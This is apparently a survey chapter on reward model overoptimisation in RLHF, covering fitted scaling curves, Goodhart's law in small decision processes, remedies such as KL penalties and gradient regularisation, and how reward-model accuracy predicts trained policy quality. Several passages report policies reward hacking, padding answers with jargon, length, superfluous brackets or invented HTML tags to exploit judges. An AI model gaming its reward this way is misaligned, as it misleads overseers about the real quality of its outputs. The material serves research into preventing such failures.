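A reversal needs a different kind of error, concentrated among the outputs with the highest learned rewards. Output d is an extreme case. More realistically, a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was usually better may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps, and few answers in its training data are long enough to correct this.

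*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model trained on legal questions. Across three early checkpoints, the learned reward rose from −0.350 to −0.342 and then −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% and then 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average.

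A constant offset, by contrast, does no harm in a one-step task. Best-of-n still picks the same output, and policy-gradient methods usually subtract the average score before each update, which removes the offset.

### The fitted curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study in which a large gold model stood in for the true reward. They wrote D for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

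best-of-n: D(α − βD)

reinforcement learning: D(α − β ln D)

The constant α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at D = α/(2β) and the gain is gone at D = α/β, where the KL distance is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, that ratio is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

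"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that noise lowers α and that failures on outputs unlike the training data account for most of β. β fell steadily as reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so larger reward models mainly made the true reward start falling later and fall more slowly.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, while going over the same data four times made no difference. The effect of data size was less regular than that of model size, and Farias points out that the 2022 study never found an explicit law for it.

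A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The gold reward of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between learned and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. The study tested only these two sizes and warned that the curves might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

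Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy in KL distance than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL distance is a poor measure of how hard different methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal learned reward instead, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The curve also applies to methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The fit's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

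### Other shapes of the curve

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes for best-of-n and related methods:

- The true reward rises throughout, as with plain noise.
- It rises and then falls, as in the four-output example.
- It falls from the start. This happens in one of Wahi's examples, where the learned reward overrates an output that already makes up half of what the policy produces.
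- It falls and then rises, for instance when good outputs are rare but have the highest scores, and mediocre ones that score fairly high are worse than average.

With best-of-n, the curve has at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned reward increases, as it does from a to d. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that this holds for any bounded true reward, but that is too general. In one counterexample, four outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.0999 and 0.0001, from lowest to highest learned reward, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. By the formula above, the average true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 3, falls to 0.01 at n = 100 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 10,000. An experimenter who sees the true reward fall has usually passed the best n, but can't be certain.

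To test how small an error can cause this, the same researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the learned reward equal to the true one, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. The true reward again rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Even when the error affected only the top 5% of responses, ordinary best-of-n did noticeably worse from about n = 50 than a softened version, which picks randomly among the n outputs but favours those with higher scores.

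### Goodhart's law in small decision processes

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often it applies in environments small enough to solve exactly. They used gridworlds, a grid with a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to make learned rewards of varying quality. They then computed the policy at a series of optimisation strengths, from nearly random to nearly perfect.

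In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the policy was optimised harder. A fall was more likely when the reward used for training was further from the true one, but the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends on how the rewards were generated, and none came from fitting comparisons, so it does not estimate how often a recovered reward will fail in this way.

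Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so its return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because a policy that does more of one thing has to do less of another.

A simplified example has only two frequencies: how often a robot delivers a parcel and how often it rings a doorbell. The robot has three minutes. A delivery takes three minutes and a ring takes one. The true reward is 1 per parcel, and the learned reward adds a mistaken 0.5 per ring. Starting from an idle robot, the quickest way to raise the learned reward is to increase deliveries and rings together, two to one, until the three minutes are full. The robot then averages 0.86 deliveries and 0.43 rings, which is possible because it can choose between them at random. After that, the learned reward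 can rise only if the robot replaces deliveries with rings, which add more learned reward per minute. When the robot only rings doorbells, the learned reward has risen from 1.07 to 1.5 and the true reward has fallen from 0.86 to 0.

While the robot had spare time, the error in the learned reward was harmless. The true reward began to fall when training reached the limit of what is possible and had to change direction to follow it. In a larger problem, the policy reaches many such limits, and after each change of direction, further training can lower the true reward. The risk grows as training continues, because each new direction gains less learned reward for the same amount of change.

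That last fact leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the learned reward from the true one, after removing shaping. (This angle is one of the STARC distances.) Training should stop once

gain in learned return / change in policy < sin θ × size of the learned reward

For the robot, θ is 26.6 degrees and the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side is 1.12 while both frequencies grow and drops to 0.16 along the edge, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping by this rule avoids a decline under any true reward within the angle θ, and it did so in all their experiments.

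The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Stopping early lost on average about 10% of the true return in random environments and 44% on the cliff grid. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

### Comparing the remedies

Five kinds of remedy act while the policy is being trained:

| Remedy | How it works | What it costs |
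| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance penalty | Lowers the score of policies far from the starting one | Also blocks good changes |
| Early stopping | Ends training before the true reward falls | Some true-reward measurements, or a limit on the reward's error |
| Worst-case training | Finds a policy that does acceptably under every plausible reward | A guess at how large the errors are |
| Gradient regularisation | Steers training away from sharp peaks in the learned reward | A second gradient calculation per update |
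| Fresh labels | Corrects the reward on the outputs the policy now produces | Labelling, and refitting the reward |

**Distance penalty.** The penalty subtracts λ times the KL distance from the learned reward. In the four-output example, the ideal policy under this penalty earns the following true reward:

| λ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

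So the penalty only determines where on the curve training ends. The peak remains, and a badly chosen λ is as harmful as a badly chosen n. Gao and colleagues found the same with language models. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it, although they suspected that other training settings might change this.

Wahi shows that limiting the distance from the starting policy also limits how much more the learned reward can come to overrate the policy. If the reward's errors span a range of M, the overrating can grow by at most M × √(KL/2). This bound is useful close to the starting policy, but at n = 11 in the example it is 0.81, while the actual growth is 0.09. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa and colleagues (2024) showing that policies can still exploit the learned reward under a KL penalty if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed,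 meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

**Early stopping.** The learned reward can't show when to stop, because it is still rising when the true reward peaks. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of outputs with both learned and true scores and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops increasing. It needs the true scores only once and doesn't need access to the policy. The true scores would have to come from experts or from a model too slow to use in training. A small sample can also miss the rare outputs, such as d, that cause the decline.

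The most obvious form of worst-case training maximises the lowest return that the policy could have under any plausible reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. The resulting policy spreads probability evenly over several outputs, regardless of which one the learned reward ranks first. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the largest gap between the policy's return and that of the best policy under the same plausible reward. In practice, this adds a small bonus to some scores and takes almost no extra computation.

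They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest gold reward that each method reached, as an improvement over the starting policy:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no correction | 1.27 |
| PPO, no correction | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
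| Worst-case return | 0.79 |

These results are peaks, so someone still has to know when to stop optimising. The researchers also used the gold model to set the initial size of the plausible errors and to tune the method, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown.

The proof that the regret version is at least as good assumes that the learned reward ranks the outputs correctly, which it does not do in the four-output example. If the scores may be wrong by a total of 1, the worst-case-return policy divides its probability equally between b, c and d and earns 0.47. The worst-case-regret policy puts 53% on d and earns 0.41. Both are much better than the 0 from fully maximising the learned reward, but well below the peak of best-of-n.

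In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) assume that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. If the learned reward jumps when only the formatting changes, the jump is probably an error. They penalise the size of the training gradient, which pushes the policy towards regions where small changes make little difference to the score. They estimate the penalty's effect by shifting the parameters slightly along the gradient, computing the gradient again and taking the difference.

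They compared this with a KL penalty, tuning both. On general instructions, the figures are the share of answers that a GPT-4.1 model preferred to a reference answer. On school mathematics, a small language model supplied the reward, and the figures are true accuracy:

| Training | Instructions, 1.5B model | Instructions, 3B model | Mathematics, 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
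| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

A less direct method also worked in some cases, although it needs many more training steps. It keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy, initially the starting policy, with the current one. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it made no difference for the strongest model tested.

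Gradient regularisation is weak against errors in the learned reward that cover a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then lead the policy towards the error, and that the small gradient there would look reassuring. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, so the support for using the method on text is mainly experimental. The experiments can't be compared directly with those on worst-case regret, because the models, tasks and judges all differ.

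**Fresh labels.** New comparisons can correct the learned reward, which the other remedies leave unchanged. They work best when the compared outputs come from the current policy. In the four-output example, only 2% of pairs drawn from the starting policy compare d with another output, but 19% of pairs drawn from best-of-11 do, so a few dozen labels on best-of-11 pairs are likely to expose the error.

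From their fitted curve, Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting the same total distance D into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The gold reward would increase by

βD ln k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the gains as diminishing. New rounds reduce only the losses that β describes, not those from noise. The 2022 study did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh labels can also fail to correct the reward model, as happened with the assistive robots, where it kept learning the wrong cause.

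Karwowski and colleagues suggest combining new labels with their stopping rule. When the rule stops training, the experimenter improves the learned reward until the remaining uncertainty is small enough to continue safely, then resumes training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided the experimenter can keep obtaining more accurate rewards and knows how accurate each one is. The experimenter would need labels only at the points where the plausible rewards imply different next steps.

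## How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the outputs

Training a policy takes far more computation than scoring a few thousand test pairs, so developers choosing among several reward models tend to compare their ranking accuracy first. This works only if the more accurate reward model also leads to better outputs.

### Accuracy depends on the test pairs

In the four-output example, the learned reward orders the three pairs that include d incorrectly and the other three correctly, so its accuracy over all six pairs is 50%. But the starting policy rarely produces d. Two outputs drawn from it differ with probability 0.6238, and exactly one of them is d with probability 0.0198. Accuracy on pairs of differing outputs drawn from this policy is therefore 1 − 0.0198/0.6238, or about 97%.

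Other reasonable tests give other results for the same learned reward:

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Distinct pairs from the starting policy | 97% |
| Each of the six pairs once | 50% |
| Distinct pairs from best-of-11 | 43% |
| The best output, c, against the other three at once | 0% |

In this example, the true reward peaks at best-of-11, yet the learned reward correctly orders fewer than half of the pairs of different outputs from that policy. About two thirds of all pairs drawn contain c twice and are excluded from the test, and more than half of the remaining pairs include d. Low accuracy on a policy's own outputs therefore doesn't mean that the outputs are bad, although here it is a sign that more selection will lower the true reward.

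A less accurate reward can also be the better one to optimise. Suppose a second learned reward swaps the scores of a and b and gets everything else right, including d. The pair of a and b makes up 48% of the distinct pairs from the starting policy, so accuracy is only 52%. The table gives the average true reward when each learned reward selects the best of n outputs:

| n | Wrong about d (97% accurate) | a and b swapped (52% accurate) |
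| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The reward with higher accuracy on the starting policy's pairs is the better one for 4 draws but the worse one for 11 or 64. Accuracy weights each mistake by how common it is before optimisation, and optimisation changes those frequencies.

### If the errors were independent noise

Accuracy has an exact relation to the outcome in one simple case. Suppose that the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. As the previous section showed, selecting outputs by such a reward turns each unit of learned gain into Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) units of true gain. Accuracy depends on the same two variances, so it determines this fraction:

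1. Draw two outputs at random and take the gap between their true rewards and the gap between their learned rewards. The correlation ρ between the two gaps satisfies ρ² = Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)), which is the fraction we want.
2. Plot many such pairs, with the true gap on one axis and the noise on the other, scaled so that the cloud of points is round. The true gap is positive in one half of the plane. The learned gap is positive in another half, rotated by an angle φ for which cos φ = ρ.
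3. The learned reward orders a pair wrongly where only one of the gaps is positive. This happens in two wedges of angle φ, which contain φ/π of the points, so accuracy = 1 − φ/π.
4. Solving for φ and squaring its cosine gives

true gain per unit of learned gain = sin²(π(accuracy − 1/2))

Without the square, the formula gives ρ. This is the gain in true reward from picking the best of n outputs by learned reward, as a fraction of the gain from picking by true reward. It is the same for every n.

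| Accuracy | True gain per unit of learned gain | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A reward model with 65% accuracy still yields almost half of the possible gain, but it overstates the improvement nearly fivefold.

The formula assumes that the noise is equally large for good and bad outputs and unrelated to anything else about them. It also assumes that the test pairs are random draws from the policy being improved, and that the test labels are always right. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model that agrees with 75% of them actually orders 81% of the pairs correctly, and the true gain is 0.69 per unit instead of 0.50. Test sets that pair an excellent answer with an obviously bad one make the formula overestimate the gain, because they raise accuracy without improving the reward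 model.

In the four-output example, the formula uses the accuracy of 97% to predict a ratio of true to learned gain of 0.99. The actual ratio is 0.90 for best-of-4, 0.10 for best-of-64 and −0.63 for best-of-256, because the only error is on the output with the highest score. Similarly, the formula predicts 0.95 from the accuracy of the learned reward for the itch-scratching robot in the 2022 experiments, but the trained policy almost never succeeded.

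### Ninety combinations of true and learned reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts output quality in language models. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gives 90 combinations. Any of the ten reward models can score any policy, so the design needs only ten policies for each optimisation method, but the 90 results are not independent.

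The researchers optimised a Llama 3 policy with best-of-1,280 and with PPO, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measured the outcome with the *normalised drop ratio*:

(J(π̂) − J(start)) / (J(π trained on the true reward) − J(start))

A higher ratio is better, despite its name. A ratio of 1 means that the learned reward worked as well as the true one, 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means that the outputs got worse. Both policies use the same settings, so a weak optimiser affects both the numerator and the denominator.

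They compared these ratios with accuracy on RewardBench, using its 2,733 distinct prompts both to test the reward models and to optimise the policies:

| | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Linear correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well accuracy identifies the best reward model. It would average 1 if the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy, and 0.31 if one of the nine were picked at random. Accuracy is clearly informative, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to very different ratios. If the errors were independent normal noise and the test pairs came from the policy, the best-of-n ratio would rise steadily with accuracy, and the rank correlation would be close to 1.

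The PPO correlation is also not reliable to two decimal places. When Wen and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the condition with no penalty gave a rank correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. A small penalty raised it to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model was then less often the best one, and its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

For best-of-n, accuracy on one type of prompt mostly predicted results on the same type. Results on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics but only 0.24 with accuracy on code. With PPO, this pattern largely disappeared, and results on mathematics correlated less with accuracy on mathematics (0.15) than with accuracy on safety prompts (0.31). This is probably because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so an error on one type can affect the others. Rewording the test prompts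 had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n but steadily weakened it for PPO.

Testing reward models on responses from the policy's own model did not consistently make their accuracy a better predictor of output quality. For best-of-n, the rank correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own responses and 0.75 with RewardBench's original mixture, while for PPO it was 0.65 and 0.61. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a top response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further from its starting point and the policy spends more of its training producing high-scoring responses.

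Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the outputs from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For the same total number of responses, having more responses for fewer prompts was still generally better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two, so the researchers also simulated annotators who could make only a fixed number of comparisons. Extra responses still helped for best-of-n, though less when that number was small, and had no significant benefit for PPO. The match between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy barely predicted output quality (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

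Wen and colleagues also compared their best-of-n results with the noise model, which they solved numerically but which reduces to the sine formula above. Some pairs of true and learned rewards were far from the predicted curve. The true reward hardly fell as selection increased when it was the model trained without flipped labels, but when it was the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, it fell noticeably under nearly all the learned rewards, including some with similar accuracy. The assumed noise never causes such a fall, so even reward models that differ only in randomly flipped labels can have more systematic errors than the noise model assumes.

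That experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts output quality, because all ten reward models share a starting point and a set of prompts. The correlation was lower when the reward models learned from different amounts of data than when they differed in size. The researchers suggest that varying the amount of data produced reward models too similar in accuracy to tell apart.

### Are moderately accurate reward models better?

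Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies come from reward models of moderate accuracy. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and they varied the accuracy of these models by stopping their training after between 2 and more than 5,000 steps. They measured accuracy as the share of correct yes-or-no classifications, so it is not directly comparable with accuracy on pairwise comparisons.

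The main difficulty is how they judged the policies. They used three further reward models, which were hardly more accurate than the best ones they were testing:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

A policy that gets a higher score from such a judge may have improved, or it may have moved towards the judge's errors. The training settings also list only one random seed, and the researchers looked for the best result across many combinations of reward model and training length. When results are noisy, the highest score can easily come from a reward model with mid-range accuracy because more of the models fall in that range.

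Their explanation is not consistent across tasks either. For relevance, the best reward model gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one. For factuality, the best model's scores were higher but less varied, and for completeness they were lower but more varied. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that each task needs a different kind of reward. That is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any pattern.

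Later experiments with larger models confirm that the most accurate reward model does not always train the best policy, though they do not establish that moderate accuracy is best in general. In one comparison from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters did well on a fixed test, but a judge with 1.7 billion trained the best policy. The larger judge gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise argues that training depends on reward variance as well as accuracy.

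### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over the others.

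Another experiment used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of the responses selected with it was 0.87, higher than in the 90-combination experiment. Of the benchmark's categories, factuality predicted the average test result best.

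The result was different when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Very low benchmark scores went with worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation achieved on the same preference data. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint over a range of settings, which may have hidden some of the differences.

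Several of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. The researchers had built them from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from Tulu. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so even a fairly small difference in lineage can matter. Training the reward model only on prompts unlike those used for the policy also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model. They found a similar gap between best-of-n and PPO with other benchmarks.

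Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward and averaging three runs. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not penalize a misordered pair if the learned reward scores the worse response below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the increase better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

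A stronger claim for a new metric comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*. They studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response, and noticed that the choice is often right for the wrong reason. For example, one such model preferred a comforting reply to an upset user because it had bullet points. Their *fidelity score* counts a choice only if it is right and the reasoning matches a reference explanation, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro both writing the references and judging the match. The table gives the correlation of each metric with the average result of the trained policies:

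| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 |

(PPE is a collection of 16,038 chatbot comparisons with human votes, which Frick, Li and colleagues describe in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.)

These correlations appear to come from only seven policies, and one policy largely determines the correlations for accuracy. The reward model RRM-32B had ordinary accuracy, but the policy trained on it collapsed. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy. The fidelity score on HelpSteer3 still correlates more strongly, at 0.90. There is no good reason to exclude RRM-32B, since a developer would want to predict a collapse, but a correlation that rises from 0.37 to 0.81 when one reward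 model is removed is a weak basis for a general conclusion. Lai and colleagues also trained two of the seven reward models to do well on essentially the fidelity score, and these produced the two best policies. The results support that training method, but they are a less independent test of the metric.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, test whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Both responses in each of their 2,830 pairs are generally good, but one goes against the user's stated needs. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on these pairs and the quality of the outputs was 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

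Ma and colleagues describe their correlation as strong, but with six reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their confidence intervals cover the accuracy of each reward model, not the correlation across models. The least accurate of the six produced the second-best outputs with both methods. That one model has a large effect on the correlations, which would be 0.70 and 0.90 without it. The PPO results also vary a lot. With one reward model, the policy went from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions and from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society.

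### Why the results disagree

The table lists correlations for accuracy, except for RewardBench 2, where it uses the overall benchmark score. It also includes results from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which compares a new multilingual benchmark, CARE, with an existing one.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation with the result | What the authors propose |
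| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | More responses per prompt |
| | 10 | PPO | 0.61 | |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | RewardBench 2 |
| | 17 | PPO | Levels off | |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Below 0.4 | Harm-aware accuracy |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 | Fidelity score |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 | Personalized RewardBench |
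| | 6 | PPO | 0.37 | |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | 17 | GRPO | Above 0.77 on CARE, below 0.32 on the older benchmark | CARE |

Part of the disagreement is statistical, because a correlation depends on how widely the reward models differ in accuracy. The 113 models include very weak ones, whereas the seven in *R-Align* all score between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Suppose accuracy and output quality are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.87 over a wide range. If the spread of accuracies shrinks to a quarter and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.40. So both figures could be right, and accuracy could be good for rejecting bad reward models but poor for choosing among similar ones, which is the task developers usually face.

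How well accuracy predicts output quality also depends on the optimisation method. In both studies that tried best-of-n and PPO with more than six reward models, accuracy predicted output quality better for best-of-n than for PPO. Best-of-16 picks from outputs that the starting policy already produces, so a test on ordinary responses covers most of what the reward model will have to judge. PPO changes the policy, which changes the pairs on which accuracy matters, as in the four-output example. PPO's results also vary with the random seed, the settings, and the match between reward model and policy.

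Some of the reward models also differ because their training labels were randomly flipped, which produces errors that are at least partly like noise, and accuracy summarizes such errors reasonably well. Others come from different developers and differ in their base models, data and biases, such as favoring bullet points, and two of them can reach the same accuracy while making very different mistakes.

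The studies also define a good output differently. Wen and colleagues and Shang and colleagues use another reward model as the true reward, Malik and colleagues mostly use tests with checkable answers, and Ma and colleagues use a language model given a list of the user's needs. A benchmark tends to predict best when it tests the same thing as the final evaluation. This may explain much of CARE's advantage, and it means an accuracy figure is nearly useless as a predictor unless the test set is named.

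Finally, five of the six studies in the table test a benchmark or metric that their own authors designed, and those authors also chose the policies, the final evaluation and the measures used for comparison. Four of the five report that the new measure does better than an older one. None of these comparisons is an independent replication, so they may favor the new measure, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The finding least likely to reflect such a bias is that RewardBench 2 predicts the results of PPO training poorly, because the benchmark's own designers reported it.

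## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models, including two with almost the same accuracy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward orders 82.8% of the test pairs correctly, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B orders 82.6%. Training the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with the Skywork model raised its average true reward by 0.39, but training it with the InternLM2 model lowered it by 1.95. For OLMo-2-1B, another small language model, the InternLM2 model produced the largest gain of all 13.

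A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them and on how often the current policy produces each output. With only a few outputs, we can work out both effects by hand.

### The push on each output

A softmax policy over a short list of outputs has one adjustable number per output, called a logit, and turns the logits θ into probabilities:

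πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

Raising θᵢ slightly makes output i more likely and all the others less likely. The effect on the average learned reward Ĵ, per unit of change in θᵢ, is

push on output i = πᵢ × (r̂ᵢ − Ĵ)

The bracket is the output's advantage over the policy's current average. A policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to its push, so an output needs both a high reward and a reasonable probability to gain much. In the four-output example, the average is 0.431 under the learned reward and 0.421 under the true one:

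| Output | Probability | Push, learned reward | Push, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.50 | −0.1155 | −0.1105 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.0207 | 0.0237 |
| c | 0.19 | 0.0891 | 0.0910 |
| d | 0.01 | 0.0057 | −0.0042 |

Output d has the highest learned reward, but the push on c is about 16 times as strong as the push on d. After a small step, c has gained 58 times as much probability as d. Best-of-4 instead multiplies the probability of c by 2.9 and that of d by 3.9, so it favours d, the overrated output, from the start.

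Gradient training would eventually move to d, but it would take a long time. Once a and b have almost disappeared, the average is about 0.9 and only d is still clearly above it. If d then has a probability of 0.01, the push on it is 0.001, about a ninetieth of the first push on c.

### A perfect ranking that hardly trains

Suppose a learned reward gives a, b, c and d the values 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and −1, which order all six pairs correctly. Including d lowers the average slightly, to 0.486, so a, b and c are each about 0.015 above it. The push on c is 0.0031, about 29 times weaker than under the true reward.

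The direction is wrong too. Since a, b and c have nearly the same advantage, the most common of them gets the largest push, and that is a. The first step makes a more likely and the other three less likely, including c. The effect on the average true reward is easy to calculate, because it changes at a rate equal to

Σᵢ (push on i under the learned reward) × (push on i under the true reward)

The table compares four reward functions. The last one gives c a reward of 1 and orders the other three outputs backwards:

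| Rewards of a, b, c, d | Accuracy over the six pairs | First push on c | First change in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0 (true) | 100% | 0.091 | 0.0211 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 50% | 0.089 | 0.0213 |
| 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, −1 | 100% | 0.003 | −0.0003 |
| 0.01, 0, 1, 0.02 | 50% | 0.153 | 0.0228 |

Both rewards with 50% accuracy start slightly faster than the true reward, and the perfectly accurate one starts by making the policy worse.

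Multiplying the flat reward by a constant does not fix this, because it changes the size of the step but not its direction. The flat reward's range is already wider than the true reward's, and nearly all of it separates d from the rest. If both rewards had the same range, the push on c would be 49 times weaker instead of 29. If they had the same standard deviation under the starting policy, it would still be 16 times weaker.

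### Three theorems on reward variance

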